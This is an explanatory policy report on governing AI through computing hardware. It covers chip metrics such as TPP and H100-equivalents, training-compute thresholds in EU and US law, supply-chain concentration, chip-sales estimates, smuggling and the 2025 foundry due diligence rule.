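# Computing Chips as a Regulatory Lever: Detectability, Excludability and Quantifiability

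## AI chips and the argument for regulating them

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the hardware that supplies it. Governments have begun to regulate AI through compute. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train.

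These policies rely on the claim that large quantities of compute are detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Compute is detectable if an outside party can find out that it exists, where it is and whether it is in use. It is excludable if a government or a seller can keep a particular party from possessing or using it. It is quantifiable if regulators can measure, report and check the amount in agreed units. All three properties are matters of degree, and on the same view the other ingredients of AI are much less detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

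### Chips, data centres and the cloud

The central processor in an ordinary computer has a few powerful cores, which handle only a few tasks at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images, spreads its work over many cores running in parallel. Most current AI uses neural networks, whose arithmetic consists largely of identical matrix multiplications. Hwang (2018) explains in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that this uniformity lets a GPU divide the work among its cores and finish faster than a central processor, even though each GPU core is weaker. GPUs thus became the main tool of machine learning more or less by accident. Companies have since designed chips specifically for machine learning, such as Google's TPU.

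In policy usage, an AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor designed or widely used for AI, such as Nvidia's H100. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that in 2022 these chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced. A rule limited to AI chips would not cover the chips in phones, cars or games consoles.

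One chip cannot train a large model. Manufacturers mount several in a server, a single machine with its own memory and network connections. Nvidia's DGX server holds eight H100s and draws about 10 kilowatts. Operators then connect thousands of servers with fast cables to form a cluster, which works as one system, and house it in a data centre, an industrial building with the necessary power supply and cooling. Sastry and colleagues calculate that the 2,500 servers in a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. The largest data centres cover the area of several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars. By one estimate they cite, only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023.

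Most AI developers don't own such a building. They rent from a cloud provider, which lets customers use its chips over a network and commonly bills them by the chip-hour. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this business outside China. The firm that uses the chips is therefore often not the firm that holds them, and the two may be in different countries, so a rule about possession may not cover the user.

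AI chips are used for training and inference. In training, the developer passes a vast body of data through the network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The result is a file of weights. Inference is running the finished model, which means feeding a new input through those weights to get an answer. A training run takes far more compute than any single answer, but models produce so many answers that inference uses most of the world's AI compute. Amazon's cloud business once said that inference made up 90% of its workload.

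For a regulator, the difference in scale between training and running a model matters more than the totals. Training a leading model takes thousands of tightly connected chips. Running a single copy of the finished model may take only a few dozen, and some small models run on a phone. In 2018, Hwang expected training to stay in a small number of central facilities while inference spread to devices. Rules about large clusters therefore work much better for regulating how models are made than how they are used.

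### Why a chip is easier to control than a file

Building an AI model takes three technical inputs: data, algorithms that specify how to process the data, and compute to run the algorithms. It also takes talent, meaning people who know how to combine the three.

Data and algorithms are information, which can be copied at almost no cost. Once a researcher has posted a training method online and others have downloaded it, deleting the original does not remove their copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A chip, by contrast, can perform only so many operations per second, so the capacity one customer is using is unavailable to anyone else at that moment. (A provider can split a chip's time among several customers, but each share leaves less for the others.) Economists call such a good rivalrous. Whoever holds the chip can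 also shut a user out, for example by unplugging the network cable. An intruder can therefore keep a copied dataset for good but loses a hijacked cluster as soon as the owner notices.

Talent is hard to regulate for different reasons. People cannot be copied, but governments in free societies cannot confine or monitor them as they might monitor a warehouse of machines, and measures of skill such as citation counts are poor.

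Training an AI model takes an enormous physical effort, but the result is a file that a thief can copy. This weakens the comparison that Sastry and colleagues draw between compute and uranium. They liken an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, and they are encouraged that inspectors have kept account of nuclear material for decades. But a would-be bomb-maker who obtains a weapon design still needs enriched uranium, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive step of training. Chips also give off no radiation, which makes them harder for customs officers to detect.

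### Where the argument came from

Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, was among the first to make the case. Policy reports at the time mentioned computing power mostly in passing, as one of the things that had made recent progress possible. Hwang argued that hardware production is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and less likely to escape regulation, and called it "one tangible point of control". Hwang cautioned that this might not last, because methods that learn from few examples might reduce the need for compute, and worry about access to scarce hardware might push researchers to find such methods.

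Six years later, a paper led by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and Haydn Belfield turned the idea into a framework. Several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a company with an interest in how governments regulate compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and two other coauthors, raises this point and calls readers' suspicion "healthy".

The framework adds a fourth property, the concentration of the supply chain, and rates each input, along with the finished model, on all four:

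| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgements on a three-step scale, not measurements. Compute gets the top mark in every row, and no other input does. But its advantage is one of degree, and it is largest for detectability. Data and trained models both get a "medium" for excludability, presumably because a company can keep them on its own machines. Trained models also match compute on concentration, since only some tens of organisations work at the frontier. The ratings therefore support a weaker claim than the slogan that only hardware is controllable.

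On this account, control of compute gives a government three capacities. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required US companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Another order revoked it in January 2025, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites it as proof that such reporting is administratively possible.

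Allocation is the power to steer compute towards some projects and away from others. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US pilot scheme that could provide researchers with publicly owned compute for work on public health or clean energy.

Enforcement means preventing or responding to rule violations. One example is a chip that would exchange data at full speed only with a small, pre-authorised set of other chips, so buyers could not use it to build the huge clusters that frontier training needs. No such chip existed in 2024. Governments could already demand reports or allocate computing time, but much of the enforcement side was still a research proposal.

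Most product regulation deals with harmful uses or defective goods and leaves raw materials alone. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI too, but think they will be insufficient against the gravest risks. Copies of a model can run on modest hardware and spread like any other file, including to thieves and hostile states that ignore penalties. A single deployment that inspectors had no reason to examine could also do immense damage, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. If regulators must therefore monitor AI development as well, compute is the most practical input to monitor.

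### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the case runs as follows.

1. Large-scale compute is detectable. Thousands of chips in one place need a big building, heavy cooling and a great deal of electricity.
2. It is excludable. Someone who wants to use AI chips must either possess them or rent them from a party that does, and governments can restrict both.
3. It is quantifiable. Regulators can count chips and state their speed in operations per second.
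4. Its supply is concentrated. A handful of companies, at some stages only one, make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.
5. Advanced AI capability depends on it.
6. The benefits of controlling it exceed the costs.

Therefore compute is a good point at which to regulate AI.

The first four premises show only that control is feasible. Large cruise ships are also easy to spot, withhold and count, and very few shipyards build them, but controlling them would not help govern AI. Premise 5 gives the reason to regulate chips. Its main support is that developers have kept getting better models by using more compute over the past decade and a half. By 2024, the amount used to train notable systems had grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to the international expert assessment covered in Inside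 Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. One exception is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It reached superhuman performance with about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4, and Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls suit such specialised systems badly.

The premises also depend on one another. Premise 4 supports the first three, because a government that knows the few sellers can learn where the chips went and can order the sellers to refuse a buyer. The words "large-scale" in premise 1 make it depend on premise 5. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, say satellite surveillance is reliable for facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might fail for smaller ones. They looked at three tasks facing an international agreement on AI: keeping monitored chips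 within the rules, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Finding hidden chips is the first to become unworkable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. So if dangerous capabilities come to need less compute to train, premises 5 and 1 both weaken for those capabilities.

Premise 3 may well be true of chips even if regulators have little idea what a given developer has done with them. Ansari points out that the American, European and British arrangements have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Developers may also change the hardware they use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) treats AI chips as a strong point for governance today but allows that developers may come to use other types of compute.

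Premise 6 differs from the earlier premises because facts about semiconductors cannot settle it. It requires weighing public safety against privacy, economic growth and the danger of giving a few officials or companies power over a resource that everyone increasingly needs. The 2024 paper does not try to prove it, and its authors disagreed widely about which of the measures they describe, if any, would be desirable.

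## How computing power is measured

Quantifying compute can mean three things. A regulator may want to know how many AI chips a company has, how fast each chip can work, or how much computation the company used to train a particular model.

When Sastry and colleagues call compute easy to quantify, they mean the hardware. They treat training compute as a separate measure and concede that methods for measuring it are not yet fully standardised. The two measures are related because a cluster's specifications show whether it could have trained a model of a given size.

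The units are easy to confuse. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step. Manufacturers state a chip's speed in FLOP per second, while laws about training refer to the total number of FLOP used.

### Counting chips

Someone inside a data centre can count the servers, but outsiders have to estimate chip numbers from company accounts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it between chip models using what executives tell investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. The price alone adds considerable uncertainty, since Epoch uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024 for the H100 and its successor, the H200.

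Company disclosures provide a check on Epoch's estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Epoch's estimate was less accurate for Trainium2, a chip that Amazon designs for its own data centres. Epoch first estimated a total of 2.5 million, largely from evidence about two big sites, and Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. For Huawei, China's leading chip designer, estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis), although the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China.

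Even the word "chip" needs a definition. Huang's own count of Blackwell chips was 6 million because he counted separately the two pieces of silicon, or dies, that Nvidia joins in each package. If a treaty capped the number of chips without defining the term, the cap could be off by a factor of two.

### Rating a chip

A count also treats a weak chip and a strong one alike. To rank them, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), or BIS, the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

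TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of matrix multiplication, multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. Datasheet speeds normally include this doubling, so in practice one multiplies the datasheet speed by the bit length.

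Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number it multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and halving the length usually doubles the speed. Total processing performance (TPP) adjusts for this by multiplying trillions of operations per second by bit length, so 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

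The definition closes some loopholes. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Speeds must be for "dense" matrices, whereas Nvidia's brochures often lead with the speed for sparse ones, in which the chip skips certain zeros and appears twice as fast. Using the sparse figure for the H100 would give a TPP of nearly 32,000. Companies complained that the looser first version of the rule, from October 2022, let them do the calculation in several ways, and BIS agreed that its notes were inadequate.

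BIS also divides TPP by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies, in square millimetres, to get performance density. Without a limit on density, a manufacturer could split a powerful chip into smaller ones that each fell under the TPP limit, and the buyer could wire them together. Under the 2023 rule, the stricter tier of controls covers a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

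The results below use Nvidia's published speeds. The density calculations use die areas of 826 mm² for the A100, 814 mm² for the H100 and H20, and roughly 1,600 mm² for the B200, a Blackwell chip.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | TPP | Performance density | Speed relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 1 |
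| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 22 | 2.3 |

The A100 is just above both thresholds of the stricter tier. Half an A100 would score only about 2,500 but would still need a licence because its density would still be 6.0. A quarter of one would score under 1,600 and would not need a licence.

Newer number formats fit the TPP formula poorly because it assumes that halving the bit length doubles a chip's speed. Each chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, which gives TPPs of 40,000 and 60,000 respectively. The higher figure counts. But developers have so far used 4-bit arithmetic mainly to run finished models, so a 50% higher TPP does not necessarily mean that a chip trains models faster.

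Even so, TPP has become a general measure of computing power in US rules. Applicants for export licences must state the total TPP of each item, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a 25% import tariff on chips including those that have fast memory and a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500. A November 2026 rule on data centres sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

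### H100-equivalents

Researchers who compare countries or companies usually prefer a unit that is easy to picture, such as the H100-equivalent, which is the amount of compute with the same peak speed as one H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows Epoch in dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. The A100 has a peak speed of 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with the H100's 1,979 trillion, so it counts as 0.32 of an H100. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

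Converting chips to H100 equivalents depends on small choices, such as which specification to use. A B200 is worth 2.3 H100s by its standalone specification, but ChinaTalk uses 2.5. The difference is probably because Nvidia sells most B200s inside larger systems, where Epoch AI notes that the rated speed per chip is about 10% higher.

The choice of bit length matters more for some chips. AMD's MI250X runs at 383 trillion operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits. Under ChinaTalk's method, which uses 8-bit performance, it counts as 0.19 of an H100, well below the A100. Its TPP, calculated at 16 bits, is about 6,100, well above the A100's. Both calculations are correct, even though they rank the two chips in opposite orders.

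### Chips designed around the limits

With a numerical limit, manufacturers know exactly what they may sell. The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded both a threshold for arithmetic speed and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, cutting the exchange rate to 400 gigabytes per second but leaving the arithmetic that AI relies on about as fast as in the A100 and H100. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS dropped the data-exchange threshold in October 2023 and controlled both chips. An H800 counts as one H100 when computing power is measured in H100-equivalents, so the unit doesn't reflect the slower data exchange that kept the H800 under the limit.

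Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. This puts it just below the 2023 rule's lower tier, which begins at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density is 3.2 or more. The H20's density is low because its die is as large as the H100's but has much less arithmetic capacity, and the rule counts the whole die area when calculating density. A density limit can therefore restrict a small, efficient chip while allowing a larger one with the same TPP.

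The H20's rated arithmetic speed is 15% of the H100's, but its memory is faster, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is answering a question, because the model produces its output one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory for each token. ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models.

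The choice of measure can change the total eightfold. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government stopped sales in April 2025. Those chips equal 224,000 H100s by arithmetic speed, but nearly 1.8 million by memory speed. A figure close to the lower one is better for estimating how much AI training China can do, and a figure nearer the higher one is better for estimating how many users it can serve.

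US regulators have since added memory bandwidth to the measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of certain exports to China if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so regulators seem to have set the TPP limit to fit that chip.

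### Measuring a training run

Training compute is harder to pin down, because no meter records it. Developers and outside analysts estimate it in one of two ways. The first works from the model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, chiefly its weights. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six.

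The other method works from the hardware:

Training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Take 20,000 H100s running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

20,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

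The other method gives the same total for a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. The hardware estimate drops to 4.6 × 10²⁵ at 30% utilisation and rises to 7.7 × 10²⁵ at 50%.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, to try both methods on it. The model's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported 30.8 million H100-hours and a utilisation of around 40%, which give 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimates differ by about 16%, which is good agreement for methods that use quite different inputs, though Meta supplied all the inputs.

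An outsider with less information can get the estimate badly wrong. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on H800s. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so with 14.8 trillion tokens the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Putting all the parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much. The hardware method can also give too high a figure. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip's peak speed is twice as high, but ran far below 40% of that peak. Assuming 40% of the 8-bit peak for its reported 2.7 million chip-hours would give 7.6 × 10²⁴, more than double the correct figure.

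### The training thresholds in law

A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. These duties have applied since August 2025. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

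California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶.

A training run on the example cluster would pass the EU threshold after about 15 days. After the full 90 days it would still be well below the American thresholds, which it would reach on about day 146 if it continued. Errors in estimating utilisation hardly matter for this model because its total is far from every threshold. Errors would matter a great deal for DeepSeek-V3, which is under the EU threshold by the correct count but well over it if the analyst uses the wrong number of parameters.

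Unlike TPP, these thresholds don't depend on bit length, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. If the same 20,000 H100s did all their work at 8 bits and still ran at 40% utilisation, they would perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 90 days and exceed the American threshold without using more electricity. A fixed threshold therefore applies to smaller clusters as developers move to shorter formats.

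### Which computation counts

The six-operations rule dates from a time when developers used nearly all their training compute on one long pass through text that people had written. Much of the work now takes other forms. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the model makes ten attempts of equal length and the developer trains on one, each token kept requires 20 operations per parameter for generation, including the discarded attempts, and six for training. An estimate based only on the tokens used for training would count less than a quarter of the total.

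The hardware method, by contrast, overestimates computation when an analyst assumes 40% utilisation throughout. That figure is typical of ordinary training, but utilisation can fall far below it when chips generate text, because they have to wait for data from memory.

Legal definitions of training computation also differ in how they treat synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. A recital to the AI Act (an explanatory passage in its preamble) includes the computation used to generate such data in the cumulative total. California's statute lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but does not mention synthetic data. A developer who used 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations for training and another 10²⁵ to generate the training text would exceed 10²⁶ under the European method, but arguably not under California's. If another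 company's model generated the text, the developer may not know how many parameters that model has, and so cannot calculate the computation used.

The thresholds do not count computation used to run a finished model, though this computation can also improve results. Sastry and colleagues note that a smaller model can match a larger one if many copies produce candidate answers and the user picks the best. A company can therefore improve a model's performance without increasing its official training compute. Hardware measures avoid this problem because a chip's TPP does not depend on how the chip is used, but for the same reason they provide no information about its use.

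### Who supplies the figures

The formula for TPP is exact, but it relies on the manufacturer's claims, because the 2023 rule uses the highest speed that the maker advertises. This is reasonable when makers want to advertise high speeds, but a company whose chip is just below a limit has a reason to understate its speed. The January 2026 rule therefore requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment to China before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the exporter or the buyer, and the exporter must explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch.

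The same rule caps the total TPP of a chip's exports to China at half the TPP that the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. Multiplying units by TPP introduces no error, but regulators rely on the exporter for the number of units sold in the United States. BIS says it will routinely check such statements.

There is no equivalent of the laboratory test for training compute. The developer knows the number of parameters and tokens, the bit length and the utilisation, and the AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the developer may use either method of estimation and need only judge the result to be accurate to within 30%.

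A cloud provider can supply a partial check, because it knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. From this it can calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed, though not how much training took place. A customer who rented 500 H100s for 90 days cannot have performed 10²⁵ operations on them, even at full speed with 8-bit arithmetic. For the 20,000 chips in the example, the maximum is 3 × 10²⁶, which is above every threshold, so the regulator would have to ask the developer what it did with them.

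## Who makes the chips and how they can be traced

A regulator can count AI chips by starting at the factories instead of the data centres. Nearly every AI chip passes through a short chain of companies, each of which records what it made and who bought it. Chips are easiest to trace at the factories and become harder to trace once resellers are involved.

### From design to data centre

Most companies that design AI chips do not make them. A design is a set of files that specifies the position of tens of billions of transistors, the switches that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia sold about half of these chips, and its half provided more than 66% of the total computing capacity. Google shipped the second-largest number, mainly TPUs for its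 own data centres. Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller shares.

Outside China, nearly all designers send their files to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). TSMC builds the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers, then cuts each wafer into dies. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication.

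The logic die, which does the arithmetic, also needs data fast enough to keep working. In AI chips, that data comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all HBM. Memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading American AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

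TSMC then packages the chip by joining the logic dies and memory stacks on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This happens about eight weeks before the chip ships, and TSMC makes the logic die about eight weeks before that. A regulator with access to TSMC's packaging figures would know about two months ahead how many AI chips would ship.

The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, and the boards go into servers, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes. Nvidia builds some servers itself, and Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that these brought in about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the others and sell them to data-centre operators, directly or through distributors.

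| Stage | Main companies | Records they hold | Do the records identify the final owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Orders to the foundry, sales of each chip model | Only if the designer sells directly or keeps the chips |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Location and servicing of each machine | No |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Wafers made for each designer | No |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks sold to each buyer | No |
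| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips, with the dies and memory in each | No |
| Server assembly | Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro | Serial numbers, first buyer | Sometimes |
| Distribution | Many resellers | Invoices and shipping papers, with customs declarations held by governments | Sometimes |
| Data centre | Operators and cloud providers | Equipment inventories, customer accounts | Yes |

All of these except the customs declarations are private business records. A government sees them only if it has the legal power to demand them or the company volunteers them.

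### What concentration adds

The concentration of chip production helps with detection because the order books of TSMC and the three memory makers cover nearly all AI chip production. It also helps with exclusion because a buyer these companies refuse has few other suppliers. When the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, no other foundry willing to serve Huawei could match TSMC's technology.

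But a few companies may still be subject to several governments. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and distinguish where a firm has its headquarters from where production takes place. Swiss firms are linked to nine elements, but only one involves activity in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms are linked to one element, while four involve activity in Vietnam. They caution that neither headquarters nor production alone gives a government control. An Nvidia chip has an American designer, a Taiwanese manufacturer that uses Dutch machines, and often South Korean memory, so the United States needs the other governments' cooperation or a way to pressure their companies.

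Concentration also lets analysts check totals. They can add up the memory that the three suppliers made, subtract what went into known chips, and see what is left:

Unexplained memory = stacks produced − (chips of each type × stacks per chip, added over all types)

Epoch AI does a version of this calculation for the four largest American designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. In the last quarter of 2024, the share of memory supply that went to none of them rose to about 38%. Epoch AI notes that this fits reports of Chinese companies stockpiling memory before new American controls. That share also includes ordinary sales to smaller designers, so a high figure is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that there is a hidden stock.

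The same check works much less well for logic dies. In 2025 the four designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Most advanced logic wafers went into other products, such as phones and personal computers. Epoch AI puts the annual supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. One wafer holds about 60 dies the size of an H100's. If half of them work, 1% of that supply would yield about a million working dies, so an inspector who counted only wafers could miss a very large batch of AI chips.

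Memory counts also miss AI chips that don't use high-bandwidth memory. Groq, an American start-up, built its chips around memory on the logic die. A developer could use a similar design to avoid a memory count, but each chip would hold much less of a model, so the developer would need many more chips.

### Estimating totals from outside

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sells by dividing its revenue by the price of a chip. Google doesn't report how much it spends on TPUs, so Epoch AI first estimates that from the revenue of Broadcom, the American company that turns Google's plans into a finished design and orders the chips from TSMC. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% came from AI processors and the rest from networking chips. Google probably accounted for about 90% of the processor revenue, or $12 billion.

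The next step is the price, which neither company publishes. Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. The v7 model costs about $5,000 to make, so if Broadcom keeps 60% of the sale price as gross profit, the price is:

$5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $12,500

Epoch AI estimates that a v7 costs Google $12,000, while other analysts' estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000. The older v6e costs about $4,100. The $12 billion would buy 1 million v7s or 2.9 million v6es, and Epoch AI infers the mix from launch dates, industry reporting and conversations with experts. The mix affects total computing power less than it affects the number of chips, because the v7 is faster. A million v7s equal about 2.3 million H100s, and 2.9 million v6es equal about 2.7 million.

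In most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. It leaves out several smaller sources of chips, including Meta, Microsoft and Intel, which it thinks make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

Chip ownership also has to be inferred. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies using vendors' statements, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases, and puts a significant minority under "Other". It counts rented chips as the cloud provider's, so its figures show little about how many chips OpenAI and Anthropic use. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's chips from the total. The mistake had added around a million H100-equivalents to "Other", about 5% of the world total and enough for 50 of the 20,000-chip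 clusters in the earlier example.

A third set of estimates uses customs records to find where the chips went. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Ownership and location figures can differ because a Chinese company's servers in Malaysia count as Chinese by owner and Malaysian by location.

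Customs data are a poor guide to the chip trade in general. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips, but reported imports and domestic production account for only about half of that. One reason is that many chips enter the country inside phones, cars and computers, which customs officers record as finished products. AI chips commonly cross borders inside servers, so analysts have to infer from price and origin which servers contain them.

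Two countries' records of the same trade can also differ. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

### Where the trail breaks

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The assembler may then sell the server to a distributor, which sells it to a reseller in another country. Each company has an invoice for its own sale but may not know the whole chain. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) includes draft wording for an AI chip notification requirement in the US export regulations.

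For now, investigators have to reconstruct the chain afterwards. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) does this using Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and corporate data. The results are much less certain than production figures. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, a more than fivefold range.

Tracing can also fail before a chip is made. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI chip, and found a die made by TSMC, four years after the United States had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had made a matching die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any dealings with Huawei. TSMC could tell from its records what it had made and who had ordered it, but not who would end up with it.

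### The foundry rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with what lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule. When a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it is a restricted AI chip designed for data centres unless the exporter shows otherwise. This reverses the usual burden of proof, so a foundry can no longer rely on a customer's word alone that a die is for another use, such as cryptocurrency mining.

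*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2026, restates three ways to overcome the presumption. BIS may have approved the designer. The designer may count as "authorized", a provisional status for companies that meet set criteria. Or a BIS-approved packaging company may confirm that the finished chip has few enough transistors, which in the basic case means fewer than 30 billion, compared with 80 billion in an H100. Designers have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, and after that date an applicant counts as authorized for only 180 days.

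The rule covers packaging companies because a foundry sees only separate dies. A customer could order dies with 25 billion transistors each, which is under the limit, and have a packaging company join two of them into a chip with 50 billion. Huawei's 910C, the successor to the 910B, is made by joining two dies in this way.

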